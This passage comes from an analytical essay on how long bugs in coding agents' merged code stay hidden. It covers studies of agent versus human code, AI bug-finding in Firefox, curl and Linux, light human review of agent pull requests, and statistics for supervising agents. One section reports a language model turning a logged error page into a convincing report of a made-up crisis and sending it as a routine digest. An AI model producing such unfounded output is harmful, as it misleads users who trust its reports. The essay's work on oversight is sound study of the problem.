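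For Devin, the result depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that developers changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones. But lines in a repository often change together, and a commit that reformats 10,000 lines is a single event. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the agent and human labels at random.

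They also compared keyword rules with 618 labels that people assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored about 0.7, roughly as well as a second person. The similar shares of bug fixes in the team's first paper came from keyword rules, so those shares are only a rough guide.

### Corrections over a longer period

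Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) used newer data, from 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. It too found that developers changed agent and human code at similar overall rates. But agent code had a 46 percent higher rate of corrective changes and a 45 percent higher rate of bug fixes.

This finding agrees with the 30-day study and extends it to changes up to 13 months old. Both studies separated corrections from other changes and found more corrections in agent code. Two things make that result less certain. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data for their second paper, the finding about corrections depended on how they classified the commits. A bug fix can also replace correct lines near a faulty one, so a line removed in a fix wasn't necessarily wrong.

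Xia and Miller found that when agents had written a larger share of a project's code in one month, the rate of corrections, including those made by people, tended to be higher the next month. At least some of the extra work therefore seems to arrive quickly. The correction burden was also about 6 percent higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review.

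### Flaws that a checking tool can see

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used scanning tools to check code for mistakes before and after each of 302,579 commits by AI assistants, rather than waiting for fixes. Of the 484,366 new issues they found, 89.3 percent were code smells (signs of poor structure, such as an unused variable), 6.0 percent were correctness issues and 4.7 percent were security issues. They could track 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of each repository, and 22.7 percent of those were still present.

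| Time since the AI commit | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain hardly depends on age. If issues disappeared at a constant rate that left 21.3 percent within three months, at most about 1 percent would remain after nine months, but 22.8 percent did. Developers apparently remove most issues early and leave the rest, much as in the mixture of easy and hard bugs described earlier. However, the age groups cover different projects and tools, so the comparison is rough.

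These figures don't measure how long bugs stay hidden, because a tool could have found every issue on the first day. The 22.7 percent figure also covers mostly code smells, and an issue can disappear because someone rewrote the code for another reason. The study didn't compare AI-written code with human code, so it can't show whether AI-written flaws last longer.

Some of the cases were real bugs. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Devin made a similar mistake in firecrawl, a program for collecting web pages, by using a variable that didn't exist, and the bug lasted 42 days. Undefined names like these made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness issues. They usually cause an error as soon as the faulty line runs, so they can stay hidden only while nobody uses that part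 of the program.

### Tracing bugs back to agents

Two studies traced bug fixes back to earlier commits and found that agents introduced no more bugs than people. One possible objection is that agent code is newer, so its bugs have had less time to surface. This objection is stronger against one study than the other.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied the SZZ algorithm described earlier to 2,275 agent and 2,275 human pull requests from Python projects. They split each repository's period of agent use into quarters and compared agent and human changes from the same quarter. In every quarter, a slightly smaller share of agent changes introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last. Bugs in changes from the same quarter had about equally long to be found, so newer code doesn't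 explain this result.

The share for agents also fell over time. The researchers suggest that agents improved or that developers learned to check their work better. But bugs in later changes also had less time to surface before data collection ended on November 20, 2025, which may explain the decline. In a repository that started using agents ten months before that date, bugs in a change from the middle of the first quarter of that period would have had about 266 days to surface, compared with only 38 for a change from the middle of the last quarter. If the number of known bugs grows with the cube root of time, as Jones found for fixes in the Linux kernel, a share of 20 percent in the first quarter would fall to 18, 15 and 10 percent in the next three with no change in quality.

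This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts the largest drop at the end, but the only clear drop was between the second and third quarters.

Errors in SZZ are a bigger problem for comparing agents with people. In an earlier test, the version that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used found 67 percent of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had introduced one. If 10 percent of human changes and 15 percent of agent changes introduced bugs, a tool with similar error rates would flag about 17 percent of the human changes and 20 percent of the agent changes, making the difference look smaller than it is.

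Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a simpler method on a collection of more than 180 million repositories. They checked, each time a person fixed a bug in a file, whether an agent had made the previous commit to that file. They then divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 for the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider. All three are below 1, so agent commits came before bug fixes less often than the agents' share of commits would predict.

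A low ratio here could result from the agent's recent arrival alone. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, and an agent arrives for the last 200 and makes half of them, or 10 percent of the total. One in ten human commits fixes a bug, which gives 80 fixes before the agent arrives and 10 afterward. If half of those last 10 fixes follow an agent's commit, that is 5 fixes out of 90, or 5.6 percent. Dividing this by the agent's 10 percent share of commits gives a ratio of 0.56, even though the agent's code is no better than anyone else's.

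The method also leaves out bugs that agents fix themselves, which were the majority in the 30-day study. Khosravani and Mockus call the method's results their weakest evidence on quality because between 15 and 46 percent of later commits are missing from the collection, so the commit that seems to come just before a fix often isn't the right one.

### Silent failures in one system

The studies of fixes and reverts include only problems that someone noticed. Wu's personal-assistant system gives some idea of what those studies miss. Wu wrote it with Claude through a coding agent, so its bugs come partly from an agent. Its silent failures lasted up to 60 days, and people found most of them by reading the output.

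The longest-lasting failures arose in the connections between components, such as between the stored code and the running copy, because no test covered them. Wu also found 67 automatic checks that had silently failed, running empty commands for months. An audit of 15 of the failures found that the system's rules had prevented none in advance but would have stopped 87 percent from recurring.

In four cases, a language model turned an error into believable text. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected data, and the model used the page to write an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. If the system had crashed instead, the bug would probably have attracted attention sooner.

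Such failures could stay hidden for longer than the 60-day maximum, because the system had been running only since early March 2026 and Wu stopped collecting cases in early June. The record also includes only failures that someone noticed and investigated. It has no human-written system for comparison, so it can't show whether agents make more silent mistakes than people. If they do, studies that count fixes will make agent code look better than it is.

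### Which agents the data cover

Most of the code in these studies comes from agents of 2025.

| Study | When the changes were made | How long the study could follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | 30 days |
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025 | 90 days |
| Rahman and colleagues, first paper | Up to August 2025 | At least 5 months, about a year at most |
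| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | Up to about a year |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Up to 13 months |

The data from Liu and colleagues also extend into 2026, but none of the studies covers agents released in the second half of that year. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to notice.

The studies that rely on AIDev include very little code from Claude Code, which usually commits changes directly instead of opening pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev lists only 1,915 for the same period. The 30-day study could follow only 63 Claude Code merges for the full month.

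Some of the code that researchers count as human probably came from agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that searching for Claude Code's own account alone turned up only 3.3 percent of the commits they identified by combining several methods. Any unmarked agent code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The oldest agent changes in AIDev date from December 24, 2024, so they are less than two years old. In curl, the median security flaw lasted seven years. If agents' flaws surface at that rate, about 80 percent of the flaws in even the oldest changes are still hidden.

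## Does AI bug-finding shorten the delay?

If flaws in agents' code surface as slowly as curl's did, most will stay hidden for years. AI tools may be speeding up discovery. In 2026 they found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, some more than 20 years old. It is less clear whether they also shorten the delay for bugs developers write today.

### Reading code that nobody rereads

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives the most confident statement of the hopeful view in *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026. It argues that "the defects are finite" and that developers will finally be able to find them all. Fuzzers reach some parts of a program more easily than others. Finding the bugs they miss usually takes an expert who can reason through the source code, and such experts are scarce. An attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw, while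 the defenders could never check everything that carefully. An AI model can read every file cheaply, and Mozilla had found no type of flaw that people can find but Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can't.

In the earlier example, the 400 hard bugs took an average of 2,000 days to find, and 333 were still hidden after a year. If AI reading cut that average to 200 days, about 64 would still be hidden after a year.

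Mozilla was optimistic, but it warned that although people can still understand how Firefox works, AI-written code could become too complicated for them. Bugs in that code might then become harder to find just as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for bugs. The model first rated a program's files by how likely they were to contain bugs. Anthropic then asked many copies of the model to look for a security flaw in the program, each starting from a different file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. Another copy then judged whether the reported bug was real and important.

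This method found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Such tools detect a flaw only when they run the line with an input that makes the program misbehave, but a reader of the code can notice that such an input exists. The 16 years are counted from 2010, when developers reorganized the code and turned a mistake from 2003 into a security problem.

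### The surge of 2026

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Among the bugs Mozilla described from this work, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

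The number of Linux kernel entries per release in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. The figures come from a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. TechSpot (2026) noted that most of the entries were minor or affected obsolete drivers and features. The chart counts discovered flaws, so the rise doesn't mean that developers were writing four times as many. Maintainers removed dozens of flaws by deleting old drivers and the code for ISDN, an early kind of digital phone line.

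curl had two record releases. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the June version fixed 18 security flaws. The October version fixed 22, as Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, had announced. Many of curl's newly found flaws were very old. Posting as bagder (2026), Stenberg noted that four of the eight flaws published in April had been in the code for more than 20 years, a much larger share than among the flaws known in 2025.

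When an AI tool stops finding bugs in a program, another tool, or the same tool used differently, may still find more. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Within days, the security company Aisle found six more flaws, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. That is a vendor's account of its own success, but later events support it. On September 15, a researcher using a new Anthropic scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. In November, the same scanner produced 45 more reports, of which Stenberg and his team confirmed five as security flaws and 36 as ordinary bugs.

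### Flagging risky changes as they arrive

To shorten the delay for new bugs, a tool has to check code changes as they arrive, because finding old bugs does not help with later mistakes. Mozilla said in May that it intended to scan each change to Firefox. The curl project already uses AI tools to review pull requests, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that its merges would be worse without them, although bugs still get through.

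Qu has published figures for a related approach, a model called VulnBERT that estimates the risk that a change to the Linux kernel introduces a bug. It combines CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, with 51 features that Qu defined by hand, such as whether a change takes a lock without releasing it. She trained VulnBERT on changes up to 2023 and tested it on changes from 2024.

| Method | Bug-introducing changes flagged | Safe changes wrongly flagged |
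|---|---|---|
| Hand-defined features only | 76.8% | 15.9% |
| CodeBERT only | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| VulnBERT | 92.2% | 1.2% |

Qu also reports that 98.7 percent of the model's flags were correct. Together these rates imply that about half the changes in the test introduced bugs, a much larger share than a maintainer would normally see. If 100 of 1,000 incoming changes introduced a bug, the model would flag 92 of those 100 and 11 of the 900 safe ones. About 89 percent of its flags would then be correct, which would still be very useful.

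A more serious problem is that the test counts a change as safe if nobody had fixed a bug from it by January 2026, when Qu collected her data. A bug introduced in 2024 could therefore count only if someone fixed it within about two years. The 92.2 percent describes bugs that people found fairly quickly, and the model could do much worse on bugs that stay hidden for a decade.

The model assigned a 72 percent risk to the 2006 change that caused the 19-year netfilter leak. It detected that the change removed a line that lowered a count but kept the line that raised it. This is weaker evidence than the results for 2024 because 2006 falls within the training period.

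Qu also notes that the model misses logic errors that leave no visible pattern in the code, does poorly on bugs that span several files, and has been tried only on Linux. Reviewers still have to examine the flagged code to identify any bug, and they may find nothing.

### Why found bugs can look older when new ones are caught sooner

When developers start using a better tool, it finds both new bugs and a backlog of old ones. The old ones can raise the average age of the bugs found even if developers are catching new bugs much sooner.

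Suppose a program already has several hundred old bugs, and developers add 100 new ones every year. Before they use AI, they find 60 of each year's new bugs, at an average age of six months. With AI, they find 90, at an average age of one month. The old bugs they find are ten years old on average.

| | Before AI | First year with AI | After most of the backlog is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bugs found | 60 | 90 | 90 |
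| Average age of those new bugs | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Old bugs found | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Average age of all bugs found | 2.9 years | 6.9 years | 1.1 years |

In the first year with AI, the average age more than doubles, even though developers find more of the new bugs, and sooner. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that bugs were staying hidden longer.

Qu's kernel data may contain a real case of this. Networking bugs fixed in 2025 had a mean lifetime of 5.2 years, compared with 2.9 years over the full history, and Qu thinks developers were working through a backlog of very old networking bugs. For graphics bugs, the mean was 1.4 years in both sets. The short Git history also lowers the older figures, as explained earlier, but it would affect every subsystem that has existed since 2005.

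Catching bugs before a merge can also distort the average, because those bugs usually don't enter the records. If reviewers in the example caught 60 of the 90 new bugs before the merge, the average age in the last column would rise from 1.1 to 2.6 years.

### Bugs with no written right answer

Nearly all the figures from 2026 are about security flaws, which are often easier to confirm than ordinary bugs. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because a checking program can confirm them automatically. All 112 memory errors that an earlier Anthropic model reported in Firefox were real.

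No such program exists for a silent bug like the mail-order firm's missing postage charge. An AI reviewer might flag that foreign orders are charged no postage, but the firm could be offering free delivery abroad. If nobody wrote down the policy, someone who knows it has to confirm whether the missing charge is a bug. The rounding bug is easier to catch, since a model with general knowledge of sales tax would probably flag a line that drops fractions of a cent.

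AI tools can find logic errors when they have something to compare the code with. Stenberg observed that they can detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, which traditional checking tools can't. Of the 81 security flaws his curl team had confirmed in 2026 by November, only 14 were memory mistakes that a safer programming language would probably have prevented. Nearly all recent reports to curl involve AI, so the tools evidently find many kinds of mistake besides memory errors.

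But curl follows public internet standards and has detailed documentation and thousands of tests. Most company software has much less. Even in curl, the tools are sometimes wrong about what the program is supposed to do. Mythos reported five "confirmed" flaws in May, but three were shortcomings that the documentation already described. One of the 45 reports in November had the correct behavior backward, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. AI search could therefore greatly shorten the delay for memory errors but barely shorten it for wrong business rules.

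### Finding a bug and fixing it

Finding bugs sooner shortens their lifetimes by the same amount only if fixing them doesn't take longer. The kernel crashes in Syzbot's records took a median of 35 days and a mean of 138 days to fix. Even if Syzbot had found every bug on the day a developer wrote it, half of them would have lasted at least 35 days.

Better bug-finding hasn't made these repairs faster. Bai and colleagues found medians of 471 days in 2017 and 291 in 2018, when Syzbot was new and reported many old bugs at once. The median then stayed between 15 and 25 days for six years, while fuzzing and AI tools kept improving.

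AI can also write fixes, but some bug reports lack the information it needs. In Bai and colleagues' data, 27 percent of the fixed bugs had no reproducer, a short program that makes the crash happen again. Only 34 percent met all the conditions current repair agents rely on: a reproducer written in C, a small fix in a single file, and acceptance without revisions. Stenberg found some of the patches in November's reports almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

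Part of the backlog has therefore shifted from undiscovered bugs to known but unfixed ones. Bai and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 bugs reported to them. By November the Firefox team was spending 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they stopped accepting security reports for all of July.

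A team that can fix five bugs a week but starts to receive seven will have 104 waiting after a year, and a new report will then wait about 21 weeks for its turn. If the tools cut the discovery delay from two years to one month, users are still much better off. If they cut it from two months to one, the wait in the queue is longer than the time the tools save. The team can reduce the damage by fixing serious bugs first, as curl did in September. Curl confirmed the severe flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, but users still had to wait 29 days for the corrected version and then install it.

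Known but unfixed bugs may also be more dangerous than they used to be. Stenberg (2026) pointed out in *High-Quality Chaos* that attackers can use the same tools to find them before a project has fixed them.

### The zero-bugs test

On April 30, 2026, in *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether AI tools are close to finding every bug. He reasoned that if the tools can find almost everything, they will soon have only recent mistakes left to find. The age of newly reported flaws should then fall toward zero, and the number of bug fixes should drop. Neither had begun to fall in curl, so he concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs. He acknowledged that data from one project are weak evidence.

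The test suits the question Stenberg asked, but it will be slow to show progress. His chart plots the average age of all the flaws ever found in curl, which in April was about eight years across 188 flaws. If the next 20 flaws were all brand new, the average would still be 7.2 years. Plotting the ages of the flaws found each year separately would show a change much sooner, although even those ages could rise for a while before they fall because of the backlog effect.

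The rate of bug fixes in curl hasn't shown a clear trend since April. Its developers fixed 5.8 bugs a day in the weeks before the April release and 4.3 a day before the September release, a period that included the July break. In November they fixed about nine a day for just over three weeks. The rate depends on how many bugs remain, how many people are looking for them, and how much time the maintainers have.

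Firefox's counts are also hard to interpret. Version 150 fixed at least 316 security bugs that Mozilla had found internally, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported 167 entries for version 159 in October. The backlog may be shrinking, but Firefox has also released new versions more often since September, so each one covers less time. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explained that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them, and warned against judging security by such counts alone.

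A better test would group bugs by when developers wrote them and follow each group for the same length of time. Researchers could compare bugs from 2023 with bugs from 2026, counting only those found within three years of being written. If AI shortens the delay, a much larger share of the 2026 group should be found in the first few months. Projects would also have to record the bugs that reviewers catch before a merge, or the data would miss the bugs caught by the most successful tools.

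An early peak would not be enough to show that the delay has shortened, because the tools might be finding the easy bugs sooner and still missing the hard ones. The stronger tools of 2029 would also have to find few bugs in code from 2026. If they find as many three-year-old bugs as the tools of 2026 found in code from 2023, the hard bugs will still be going undetected for years.

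## What the delays imply for supervising coding agents

People who supervise coding agents must decide how much to check before merging a change, but they may not learn for years whether they checked enough. Some engineers want proof that a change works before they merge it, while others merge quickly and let agents fix whatever turns out to be wrong.

### How lightly people review agents' changes

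*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev had no recorded review of any kind. Many of the rest had only AI reviewers, so 84 percent had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly quote 61.4 percent as the share without recorded human review.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that developers or bots merged 57.7 percent of the accepted pull requests in the same set within six minutes of their opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

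A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Russo explains that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the account of whoever started the agent, and that person may have read the change beforehand. Projects also differ a lot. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, 28.9 percent of the agent ones and 34.5 percent of the human ones had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each. But people wrote only 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human ones, excluding commands to agents and other tools.

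*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that, within projects, agent and human pull requests get human review at similar rates. In the average project, 34.5 percent of agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of human ones were merged without it. But someone other than the author helped review only about 25 percent of agent pull requests, compared with 48 percent of human ones. Developers seem to choose what to skip, since 69 percent of changes to tests went unreviewed but only 25 percent of bug fixes did.

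Coding agents' output is growing faster than people's capacity to review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied automated accounts that run fleets of agents in leading open-source AI projects. Between January and May 2026, these accounts' merged pull requests rose from 2,491 to 7,651 a month, while the share that people reviewed fell from 31.3 to 21.1 percent. People reviewed about twice as many pull requests in May as in January, but the number merged without human review rose from about 1,700 to about 6,000 a month.

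### The case for checking first

Leonardo de Moura thinks agents should have to prove their code correct. He created Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he points out that Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that exposed private data, survived two years of code review. AI now produces code far faster than people did then, and most teams still rely on the same defenses.

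A proof covers every input, not just those someone thought to test, so it could rule out very rarely triggered bugs, which stay hidden longest. Writing proofs by hand has been too expensive for most software, but de Moura argues that AI is changing this. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. Claude then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

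That theorem doesn't cover what happens when the program opens a damaged file from somewhere else. De Moura also acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database and has an unusually clear specification. Someone still has to define correct behavior. If the mail-order firm's developer believed that sales tax should drop fractions of a cent, an agent could prove that the program does so.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, makes a more modest proposal in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025). He wants developers to see for themselves that a change works and to include an automated test that fails if someone undoes it. Agents can do much of this testing, but a person remains accountable for the result. Running each change once would catch many of the undefined names described earlier.

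Waiting for a person to check each change can be expensive. In *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), John Wang, chief technology officer of the software company Assembled, reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after his engineers adopted agents. Bug fixes wait in the same queue. If the mail-order firm's fix for the missing postage charge waits there for a week, the firm loses another $350.

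### The case for merging fast and repairing

*Harness engineering* (2026), by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, describes a team that built a product entirely with Codex. In five months, three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with roughly a million lines of code. People could review changes but didn't have to, and few checks could block a merge. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can examine.

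The evidence on repair effort partly supports this policy, because a late fix usually takes somewhat more work, not a hundred times more. Agents also do most of the repairs to their own merges. Mike Cohn's argument in Mountain Goat Software's article on the cost curve also supports it. If code is easy to change, the main drawback of a wrong decision is the wait before users can react to it, so long approval processes may do more harm than late changes.

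Lopopolo's team had agents review each other's work, used automatic rules to enforce the program's structure, and ran background agents to look for code that departed from the team's principles. The engineers had previously spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand. Lopopolo says that having so few barriers to merging would be irresponsible where agents produce little, and that nobody knows how such a program will hold up over years. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so a mistake could do only limited damage.

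Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, has gone further, as Julien Danjou describes in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*. About 40 agents work around the clock on Yegge's online game and make 175 to 250 commits a day. A build takes half an hour, so one machine can test only 48 commits a day if it tests each one separately. When more than 160 commits were waiting, Yegge stopped testing them in small batches. He now adds 120 to 150 at once and sends agents to fix whatever breaks.

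Danjou sells tools that test changes before merging them, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He agrees that testing one commit at a time can't keep up. But he objects that a fix is easy only while the agent that wrote the change still has its goal and plan available. After a large batch, other agents have to work out what 150 changes were meant to do. He adds that a broken main branch causes Yegge little trouble because Yegge works on the code alone, but for a company with several teams it would be an outage.

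Yegge's agents mostly repair failures that stop the game from building or passing its tests, and such failures have almost no discovery delay. We can therefore learn little from his experience about silent bugs, which nobody can send an agent to fix until someone notices them.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes an alternative that concentrates on finding bugs after the merge. At a company he left in 2013, about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers worked without routine code review, but about 1,000 machines tested their work constantly. Roughly 80 percent of the machines generated and ran new random tests. Running all the old tests took three months, so only a short selection of them could block a commit. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that other large organizations also test after submission because checking every change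 beforehand would cost too much.

### How many bugs are hidden at once

A simple formula gives the number of hidden bugs in a program once its developers have worked at a steady pace for long enough:

hidden bugs = bugs added per day × mean delay in days

Suppose a team adds b bugs a day over a long period of T days, for a total of b × T bugs. If each stays hidden for D days on average, together they spend b × T × D days hidden. Dividing by T gives an average of b × D bugs hidden at any one time.

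The inputs here and in the next two calculations are illustrative. A team merges 200 agent changes a day, similar to Yegge's rate, and 4 percent of them introduce a bug. The mean delay is 2.1 years, or 767 days. The team adds 8 bugs a day, so it will eventually have about 6,100 hidden bugs (8 × 767).

The 4 percent figure is close to the share of agent merges with a verified fix within 30 days, so the true share of faulty merges is probably higher. The 2.1-year figure is Qu's mean lifetime for Linux kernel bugs, which includes repair time but excludes undiscovered bugs. The calculation has to use the mean because the median, about 256 days, would underestimate the number of hidden bugs at 2,000.

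The number of hidden bugs builds up slowly. In its first year, the team will add about 2,900 bugs. If every hidden bug has the same chance of surfacing each day, about 2,300 of them will still be hidden at the end of that year. After five years, the total number of hidden bugs will be about 5,600.

Checking code before the merge reduces the number of bugs added, and finding bugs faster afterward shortens the time they stay hidden. Halving either one halves the number of hidden bugs.

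But the result depends heavily on which bugs a team catches. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard bugs, the easy ones make up 60 percent of the bugs but account for only 6 of the 806 days of mean delay (0.6 × 10). If agents repaired every easy bug as soon as it entered the code, or reviewers stopped every easy bug before the merge, users would see far fewer failures, but the number of hidden bugs would fall by less than 1 percent.

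### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 merges and nobody has reported a bug in any of them. If a share p of its merges are faulty and every bug would have shown by now, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1,000. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, because 5 percent is one in 20. If the faulty share were above 0.3 percent, the chance of a clean record would have been less than one in 20.

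Now suppose that only a share q of the bugs would have surfaced by now. A merge then has a known bug with probability p × q, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (1,000 × q)

If q is one-fifth, as for the team at the end of its first year, the upper limit on the true rate of faulty merges rises fivefold to 1.5 percent, even though the record is just as clean.

For hard bugs, the limit starts much higher. This table applies the formula to bugs that take 2,000 days to surface on average, assuming the agent made all 1,000 merges on the same day.

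| Time since the merges | Share of hard bugs that would have surfaced | Upper limit on merges with a hard bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.5% | 60% |
| 90 days | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| 1 year | 17% | 1.8% |
| 5 years | 60% | 0.5% |

At 200 merges a day, a fleet of agents reaches 1,000 merges in five days. Even if every merge contained a hard bug, there would be a 29 percent chance that none had surfaced by the end of the fifth day. A five-day record therefore provides almost no evidence about hard bugs, despite the number of merges.

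In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), published five months after he called for proof, Willison admitted that he no longer reviews every line agents write, even for production software. Claude Code kept getting simple tasks right, and he worried that each success he hadn't checked closely made him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. He called this "normalization of deviance," the gradual acceptance of a risky habit because nothing has gone wrong yet.

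The formula also applies only if mistakes are independent. An agent that misunderstands a company's tax rules may repeat the same mistake in 50 merges, and all 50 may stay hidden until the same audit. A clean record is then weaker evidence than it would be if mistakes were independent.

### When output keeps growing

A team whose output is growing will find far fewer bugs each day than it adds, even if it is good at finding them. Suppose again that every hidden bug has the same chance of surfacing each day. With H hidden bugs and a mean delay of D years, H ÷ D bugs surface in a year. If output has grown at a constant rate g for long enough, the number of hidden bugs grows at the same rate, so it increases by g × H in a year. That increase equals the bugs added (b) minus the bugs found:

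g × H = b − H ÷ D

Solving this for H and dividing by D gives the number of bugs found, which leads to a simple ratio:

bugs found ÷ bugs added = 1 ÷ (1 + g × D)

If output doubles every six months, g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by half a year, or 1.39 per year. With a mean delay of 2.1 years, the ratio is 1 ÷ 3.9, or about a quarter. When the team reaches 200 merges a day, it adds 8 bugs a day but finds only 2. A manager who divides the bugs found that day by the merges made that day will conclude that 1 percent of merges are faulty, when the true share is 4 percent.

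The team has about 1,600 hidden bugs at that point instead of 6,100, because most of its code is new. If growth then stopped, the number of bugs found per day would double within about a year and eventually reach 8, even though the quality of new changes had stayed the same. The manager might easily blame the newest model for mistakes that older models made.

Danjou reports in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that pull requests per engineer at his company, Mergify, were on pace to rise 59 percent in 2026. At that rate, the number of bugs found would be about half the number added. The fleets that Bodkin and colleagues studied doubled their output roughly every two and a half months. If that continued, the number found would be about an eighth of the number added.

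The ratio also depends on the mix of easy and hard bugs. With six-month doubling and the mix in the earlier example, developers would find 62 percent as many bugs as they added. For the hard bugs alone, the figure would be 12 percent.

### When to give an agent more freedom

A team that lets an agent merge small changes alone may later consider letting it change the database or the payment system. If the team judges the agent by its past bugs, it should compare only merges of the same age. Suppose two agents have each made 1,000 merges and introduced 40 bugs, but the first agent's merges are a year old and the second's are a month old. If each bug has a constant chance of surfacing, with a mean delay of 2.1 years, about 15 of the first agent's bugs would have surfaced and one or two of the second's. The second agent would look about ten times better, even though both introduced bugs at the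 same rate.

To avoid this, a team can group merges by month and count the bugs found within a fixed time of merging, such as 90 days, leaving out any month whose merges haven't all had 90 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues similarly dropped merges they couldn't follow for 30 days. The groups also need similar tasks, since an agent that edits only documentation will have a better record than one that changes payment code.

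Teams can easily collect some of the data if they start early. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report what share of AI-written work has defects and how long each defect takes to find, separated by severity, and record what kind of human review each piece of work had. Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and don't tell a company when to stop. That is true, but recording discovery times would at least let a company know how late its figures are.

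Bugs can stay hidden for years, so an hour of a coding agent's merges may take that long to assess. A learner driver is easier to supervise in this respect, because most driving errors show within seconds and an hour in the car provides nearly an hour of evidence.

Supervisors should wait longest before giving an agent more freedom where harm can build up unnoticed. If an agent breaks the layout of a web page, someone will probably see it that day, so a month without complaints is fairly good evidence that its layout work is sound. For accounting code, the wait may need to be at least a year. The Suspense Account bug in the Post Office's Horizon system did its damage once a year, so it might not have shown up in an eleven-month record.

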